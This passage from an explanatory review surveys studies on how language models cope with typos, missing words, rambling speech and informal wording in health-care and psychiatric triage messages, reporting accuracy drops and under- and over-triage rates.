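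Missing words appear to be worse than misspelled ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested three models with typos, missing words, and sound-alike substitutions, and missing words did the most harm. Performance was stable or better in 56% of the 270 comparisons, but in 15 it fell to less than half its original level. Nine of those 15 involved a GPT model judging the sentiment of tweets, the task closest to recognizing distress. However, none of the tasks was triage, and the heaviest alterations removed half of the words.

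Few tests include anything like the repetitions and broken sentences of someone under mental load. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 3,600 sets of patient stories, each with a clear version and two increasingly rambling ones. The most rambling versions contain fillers, repeated words and lost trains of thought. On these, accuracy fell from 98% to 79% for BERT, a small model trained on the clear versions, and from 97% to 87% for Flan-T5.

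These are small, older models, and the rambling stories also add misleading facts. In an example about psoriasis, the patient mentions hives, pollen and a new cat, which could make a doctor think of an allergy. We therefore can't attribute the lower accuracy to disfluency alone.

### Psychiatric triage and real patients' messages

No published study seems to have repeated the tests of colorful wording on the latest models. The closest test of newer chatbots is *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), which covers psychiatric emergencies and doesn't deliberately vary the writing. Each chatbot received 112 cases with four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. All but one of the chatbots came out between March 2025 and March 2026.

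The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, and recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for all 23. In 97% of all their mistakes, they rated a case as too urgent. As in the tests of suicide-risk grading, they did worst in the middle of the scale, correctly identifying only 20% of the cases that called for assessment within a week.

When the chatbots underrated an emergency, they often recognized that the person's condition had become much worse, but justified a delay because the person had expressed no active suicidal intent. That could be a problem for someone who writes "i cant go on like this" and nothing more explicit.

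A language model wrote all the patients' messages, which had a median length of 564 words and included every fact needed for the decision. When a different model rewrote them from the same facts, average accuracy changed by less than a point. These chatbots may therefore be robust to ordinary rewording, but both versions were presumably fluent. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that such messages may be less varied than the language people use when they seek help.

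They also tested the underlying models, not the products people use. They cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, made the opposite error and rated 51.6% of emergencies too low. Most of those cases were not psychiatric, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a reassuring result for a model may not apply to a product.

Models do less well on messages from real patients. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested six language models on 300 questions that people had sent to a medical website. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a macro F1 of 0.475 across four levels of urgency. Informal writing may be part of the difficulty, and so may missing information, but the study didn't compare tidy messages with untidy ones, and it excluded the shortest. The correct labels were also uncertain,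 since another model first proposed them and the two researchers changed 38%.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications* describes a system for sorting real outpatient messages. Its developers removed identifying details to protect patients' privacy, which limited their ability to check whether the system worked equally well for different linguistic groups.

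A triage model could also use a patient's style as a clue instead of ignoring it. In *BayesBench* (2026), anxious patients exaggerate their symptoms and dismissive ones play them down, so a model has to infer the patient's style to judge the urgency. Several models made smaller errors when the prompt stated the style they had inferred. But a model might also discount a real emergency because the patient sounds anxious. Mama and colleagues warn that if a prompt mentions a patient's anxiety about her symptoms, a model may lean toward a psychological explanation for them.
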